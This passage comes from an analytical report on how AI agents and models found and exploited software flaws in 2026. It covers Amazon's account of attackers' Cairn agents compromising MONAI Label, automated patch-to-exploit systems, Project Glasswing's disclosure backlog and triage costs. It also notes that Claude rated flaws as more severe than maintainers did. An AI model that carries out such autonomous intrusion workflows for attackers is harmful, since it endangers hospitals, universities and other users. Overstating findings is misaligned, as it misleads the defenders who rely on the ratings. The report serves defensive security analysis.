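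This actor does look small, at least in that it is criminal and not a state agency. The target was popular but far less well defended than Chrome. According to The Next Web, the flaw was in the program's design, not in how it handled memory. A fuzzer would probably miss such a flaw because nothing crashes, but a language model can notice it by reading the code. An attacker who bypasses the second check usually still needs a password, so the exploit alone may not have been enough to get in.

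The evidence that AI built the exploit is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. The type of flaw makes it plausible that AI found it, but a person reading the code could have spotted it too. Google's analysts do not believe the group used Gemini, and Help Net Security describes the exploit as only "likely" the work of AI. Without a record of the group's sessions with an AI model, outsiders can't tell how much its members did themselves.

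Amazon had such a record for an attack in September. Its investigators found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents to test systems for weaknesses. The attacker had left the control panel on the open internet without a password. Amazon could read the attacker's instructions and the history of the agents' actions (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

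The attacker gave the agents the addresses of machines at universities in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. The agents chose their own methods, most of which failed. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours, including an attack through a well-known old flaw, and achieved nothing. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of login details on one server.

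The agents succeeded against MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans. They went from mapping its interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, corrects a headline's claim that they took full control in that time. They gained full control in a later session, when they found a way to run commands by writing files.

In this case the agents appear to have both found and used the flaw. Amazon is highly confident that it was a zero-day because its investigators found no earlier warning, fix or mention of it. Someone could have known of the flaw privately, so Greig calls it an "apparent" zero-day. But according to the logs, the agents worked their way to the flaw from a general instruction, which is much better evidence that they discovered it than the style of a finished exploit would be.

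MONAI Label was easy to attack. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the program requires no login unless its operator turns one on, and that its latest release dates from 2024. Anyone who could reach the server could use the flaw. The attack still had serious consequences for the university, and Amazon believes, but has not confirmed, that the attacker got into a second university's network the same way. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaw is now on a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

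It is less clear that the attacker was small. Amazon links the campaign to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. It has not tied the attack to a known group or established that a government was behind it. But the method needed no state resources, since Cairn is free and the attacker's visible contribution was a list of targets and a goal.

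### How much skill an attacker still needs

The Chrome projects are strong evidence that a few experts can now do work that used to take a larger team much longer. XBOW and Calif reached similar conclusions independently, with different models and methods, and Google paid for the results. A criminal group with one expert no longer needs to find three more and keep them together for most of a year.

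The evidence about unskilled attackers is thinner. Leaving a control panel open doesn't show that the MONAI Label attacker was a beginner, since experienced people make careless mistakes too. Amazon's logs show that the attacker gave little direction, but the attacker may have been able to give more. The criminals in Google's case made errors in their implementation but still obtained a working exploit. Both cases involved targets much easier than Chrome, and neither establishes what a person without security training can do.

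Anthropic's engineers without formal security training remain the clearest example of that, but they used an unreleased model. An outsider would have to get past a commercial model's refusals or rely on an open-weight model that may falsely report success. So for now, a beginner is most likely to succeed against software like MONAI Label, where one flaw is enough and the agents can keep trying.

The public record probably understates what skilled attackers are doing. Amazon learned of the Cairn campaign because someone forgot to set a password. A careful group would leave no logs to find, and a finished exploit need not show that a model wrote it. The lack of a publicly known criminal attack built like XBOW's is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has made one. Small actors are not the only ones gaining, since state-backed groups in China and North Korea are also using AI to research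 flaws, according to The Next Web.

An extortionist may not need anything that ambitious, because many remote-work products are easier targets than Chrome and far more widely used than MONAI Label. Hacktron used AI to help analyse the compiled code of GlobalProtect, where XBOW had also found a flaw, and discovered that an attacker could log in with just a username. Its agents also found a flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let anyone run commands without logging in. Hacktron's staff are specialists, but a criminal group with one or two people of similar ability could profit from such a flaw without building a full chain.

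## Whether defenders fix flaws before attackers use them

Defenders arguably have a head start. Software makers can search their own code before releasing it, and AI companies can give defenders the strongest models first. One fix also protects every user who installs it. Open-source projects have a smaller head start because attackers can read their code too.

These advantages only help if users install a fix before an attacker has an exploit. First, someone has to confirm that the reported flaw is real, write a fix that works and release it. In 2026 AI greatly sped up the search for flaws, but it sped up the later steps much less.

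### Firefox, the defenders' best case

By early 2026, Mozilla was working with Anthropic to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high in severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

Mozilla then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and used it to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150, released on 21 April. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with a monthly average of about 21 in 2025, according to HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos*.

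TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla argues that Firefox's defects "are finite" and that it can eventually find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* calls this claim deliberately bold.

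The numbers so far don't show how close Mozilla is to that point. Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found shortly before, so a stronger model may well find another batch. Developers also keep adding new code to Firefox, which introduces new flaws.

Many of the 271 flaws may have been minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 had more than 40 entries and credited only three to Claude. One entry can cover several bugs, so the count is only a rough guide. Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found all 271. That is reassuring if it means the model isn't finding flaws beyond human understanding, but it also means a skilled attacker could have found them.

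### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, had similar success in finding flaws. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June. In October Anthropic merged the project with another programme into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

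Outsiders don't know how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Companies like Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, and Anthropic's public count covers only open-source projects, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. One encouraging sign is that businesses using Claude Security, a scanning tool Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these businesses fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers.

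The open-source figures are much less encouraging. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the count from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest one.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
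| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix has doubled, but the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog. This estimate is pessimistic because some reports are recent and others describe flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix. Anthropic may also miss fixes that projects release without announcing them.

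The main limit on fixing flaws is how fast people can check findings and write patches. Six outside security firms check the model's findings, but they had reviewed only 6,376 by November, and judged 94% of those to be real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. AI-written patches could help, but the share that were correct varied widely between teams in DARPA's final, so people still have to check them.

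In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its figures. The security company VulnCheck has since examined the figures Anthropic does publish. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, and only 15 new ones in the two months to November.

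That seems too harsh, because the ledger appears to lag behind Anthropic's headline count, which rose from 421 fixes to 629 over roughly the same period. But Anthropic has not explained the difference, and even 629 fixes is small next to 5,087 reports.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if maintainers fixed most of these flaws before anyone else knew about them, so it isn't conclusive.

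Claude seems to exaggerate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with limited time who relies on Claude's ratings will spend much of that time on less serious flaws.

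### Triage and the volume of reports

In October Anthropic expanded its direct reporting to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans by the company's strongest models for open-source projects that sign up. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the projects receive reports no person has reviewed. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to do the triage themselves.

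Early results from curl show how much work reviewing vulnerability reports can be. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low in severity, while nine were still awaiting a decision. New flaws are harder to find in curl because so many people have already searched it, but a project with fewer maintainers would struggle even if more of the reports were valid.

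Anyone can also send maintainers AI-written bug reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that it costs little to have a model find a "problem" in code, but maintainers must slowly check whether each plausible report is wrong. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, the reports would take up roughly all of one engineer's working time for those six months.

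Elastic built an AI system that triages vulnerability reports for about $2 each, or under $3,000 for all 1,390 reports. One agent assesses each report and another challenges the assessment. If the flaw looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce it on a temporary machine. In a test on 764 old reports, its conclusions matched those of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds because many reports are invalid, and a system that rejected everything would agree with the engineers on all of those. In an earlier test on 300 reports, human analysts had accepted only 68% of the ones the AI accepted, so an engineer still makes the final decision on each report. Elastic also tuned the system on more than 3,300 past reports with known outcomes, which a small volunteer project doesn't have. Even so, triage looks like the step where AI can most readily help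 defenders catch up.

The increase extends well beyond one company. Google's threat analysts found that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). A handful of vendors accounted for many of these disclosures. The rise is partly good news, since each disclosure means that someone reported a flaw instead of keeping it. But the people who decide which updates to install first also have about twice as many notices to review.

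*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at sensitive systems, so it doesn't show that AI is inherently better at finding dangerous flaws, but administrators have to deal with those flaws either way.

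Attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Even so, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the growth mainly to n-days, but its averages suggest that zero-days also rose, from about 8 a month to 11. That leaves a rise in n-days from about 3 a month to between 6 and 7.

### From published fix to working exploit

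Attackers can compare a program's code before and after a fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. With open-source software, they can sometimes start before users have an update to install. The flaw in MONAI Label, for instance, was fixed in the source code, but no release included the fix.

AI makes this comparison cheap. GPT-5.6 built Pedhapati's Chrome exploit from published fixes in three days, at a cost of $1,597. That is less than buyers on criminal forums typically offered for an n-day exploit, and Chrome is a much harder target than most. Pedhapati thinks anyone who can pay for enough use of such a model could plausibly do the same with fixes for other software.

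The experiment doesn't establish a typical price, because an attacker would have to pay for failed attempts as well.

How quickly a model can work out a flaw from its fix matters more than how much it costs to do so. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. If a model can work out those details within days, the delay protects users much less, and a company that tests updates for a month before installing them is exposed for most of that month.

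Attackers were already moving this fast in early 2026. After Hacktron's agents found the serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. The groups stole data and installed malicious programs, including cryptocurrency miners. Although a defender's AI had found the flaw and BeyondTrust had been told, customers who took a week to install the fix did so after attacks had begun. Google did not say whether these groups used AI to build their exploits.

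*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a system that Google described in November and calls exploit_agent. The system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. Google believes the hackers' attack was the first to run from start to finish without human involvement. Data on their server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

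Google did not name a group or a state, so it is unclear whether the attackers are small. But their system combines commercial models with ones that run on their own machines, and Google describes the barrier to entry as low. Someone had to build the system, but its operators now need little effort to handle each new patch, and it doesn't matter to them which websites are slow to update.

Many attempts of this kind fail. When PHP's developers patched two flaws in the language, which many websites use, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Exploit_agent also left obvious traces, which helps defenders who are watching for them. Neither the failures nor the traces protect a small site that nobody monitors, because an automated attacker can keep trying until something works.

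### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Even if defenders fix 1,000 flaws, an attacker who holds a different one loses nothing. The value of patching therefore depends on rediscovery, meaning how often two parties independently find the same flaw.

Before AI, rediscovery was rare. The RAND study estimated that other people find about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. No one has published an equally careful measurement for AI-assisted searches, but there are signs that the rate is higher. As of September, other people had patched 18 of Anthropic's published findings before Anthropic reported them. Google already knew about one of the flaws in the Chrome exploit chain that XBOW first chose, and a fifth of XBOW's reports on HackerOne were duplicates.

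Anthropic's ledger listed 1,654 duplicates in November, up from two in September. They made up 4% of all Anthropic's findings, or 23% of those listed in the ledger. The count isn't a clean measure of rediscovery, since Claude may have reported some flaws twice. The sudden jump also suggests that Anthropic updated many old entries at once.

To see how much rediscovery matters, suppose a product has 100 flaws. For each one, there is a 90% chance that the maker fixes it and users install the fix. An attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, regardless of what the defenders do.

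The chance that a given flaw is both unfixed and known to the attacker is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that none of the 100 flaws is both is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw, even though defenders have fixed nine out of ten. If they fix 99 out of 100, the chance falls to about 10%.

Suppose that both sides run similar models and tend to find the same flaws. If defenders fix what their models find, the attacker's model will probably miss the remaining flaws too. If the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw drops from 10% to 1%, the overall chance of finding any of them falls to 10%, even if defenders fix nothing more.

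But flaws can also remain because maintainers haven't had time to fix the ones they know about. An attacker with a similar model is especially likely to find these. If the chance of finding each one is 50%, the attacker is almost certain to have a usable flaw.

| Flaws fixed, with the fix installed | Attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
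| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 90%, and the rest are hard for both sides to find | 1% | 10% |
| 90%, and the rest are waiting for a fix | 50% | 99% |

Firefox may be close to the third row, since Mozilla fixed the flaws its models found. Many open-source projects look more like the fourth row. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws that still have no fix. If Schneier is right that other models find flaws as well as Mythos does, attackers can find many of the same ones. Early access helps defenders most when they have the staff to use it before attackers get similar models.

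The example has only one attacker. If ten groups search separately, each with a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that at least one group has a usable flaw is about 48%, even when defenders have dealt with 99% of the flaws. AI could therefore make software more dangerous by increasing the number of capable groups, even if each group is less likely to succeed than before. A usable flaw is not yet a finished attack, so these figures all overstate the danger for a product like Chrome, which attackers need a chain of exploits to break.

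### Who gains and who may lose

Browser makers are in the strongest position to fix flaws before attackers use them. They have large security teams and early access to models, and their products update automatically on most users' machines. Cloud services have a further advantage because they run the software and can fix it for every customer at once. Google notes that cloud services often fix AI-found flaws this way without public disclosure.

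Cloud customers are less safe if they install third-party software on rented machines and don't keep it up to date. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers got in through third-party software in 44.5% of the cases Google observed on its cloud in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. The attackers mainly used flaws that were already public.

Volunteer projects may not be able to fix flaws before attackers use them, at least for now. They receive the same flood of reports as a company but can't assign more engineers to handle them, and attackers can read their code. Free scans help if a project has someone to deal with the results, but otherwise they mostly add to the backlog.

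Old devices are more exposed because many of them will never get a fix. Totolink, which makes firmware for home and office routers, was among the vendors with the most disclosures in 2026. People rarely update their routers. Edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited between January and August.

Hospitals are probably among the losers too, although there is little direct evidence yet. They keep expensive equipment for many years, often can't change its software without the manufacturer's approval, and can't easily switch it off for an update. Factories and utilities have similar problems. Anthropic has enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems, which may help them find flaws and block access to vulnerable machines, but it won't produce fixes for machines that manufacturers no longer support.
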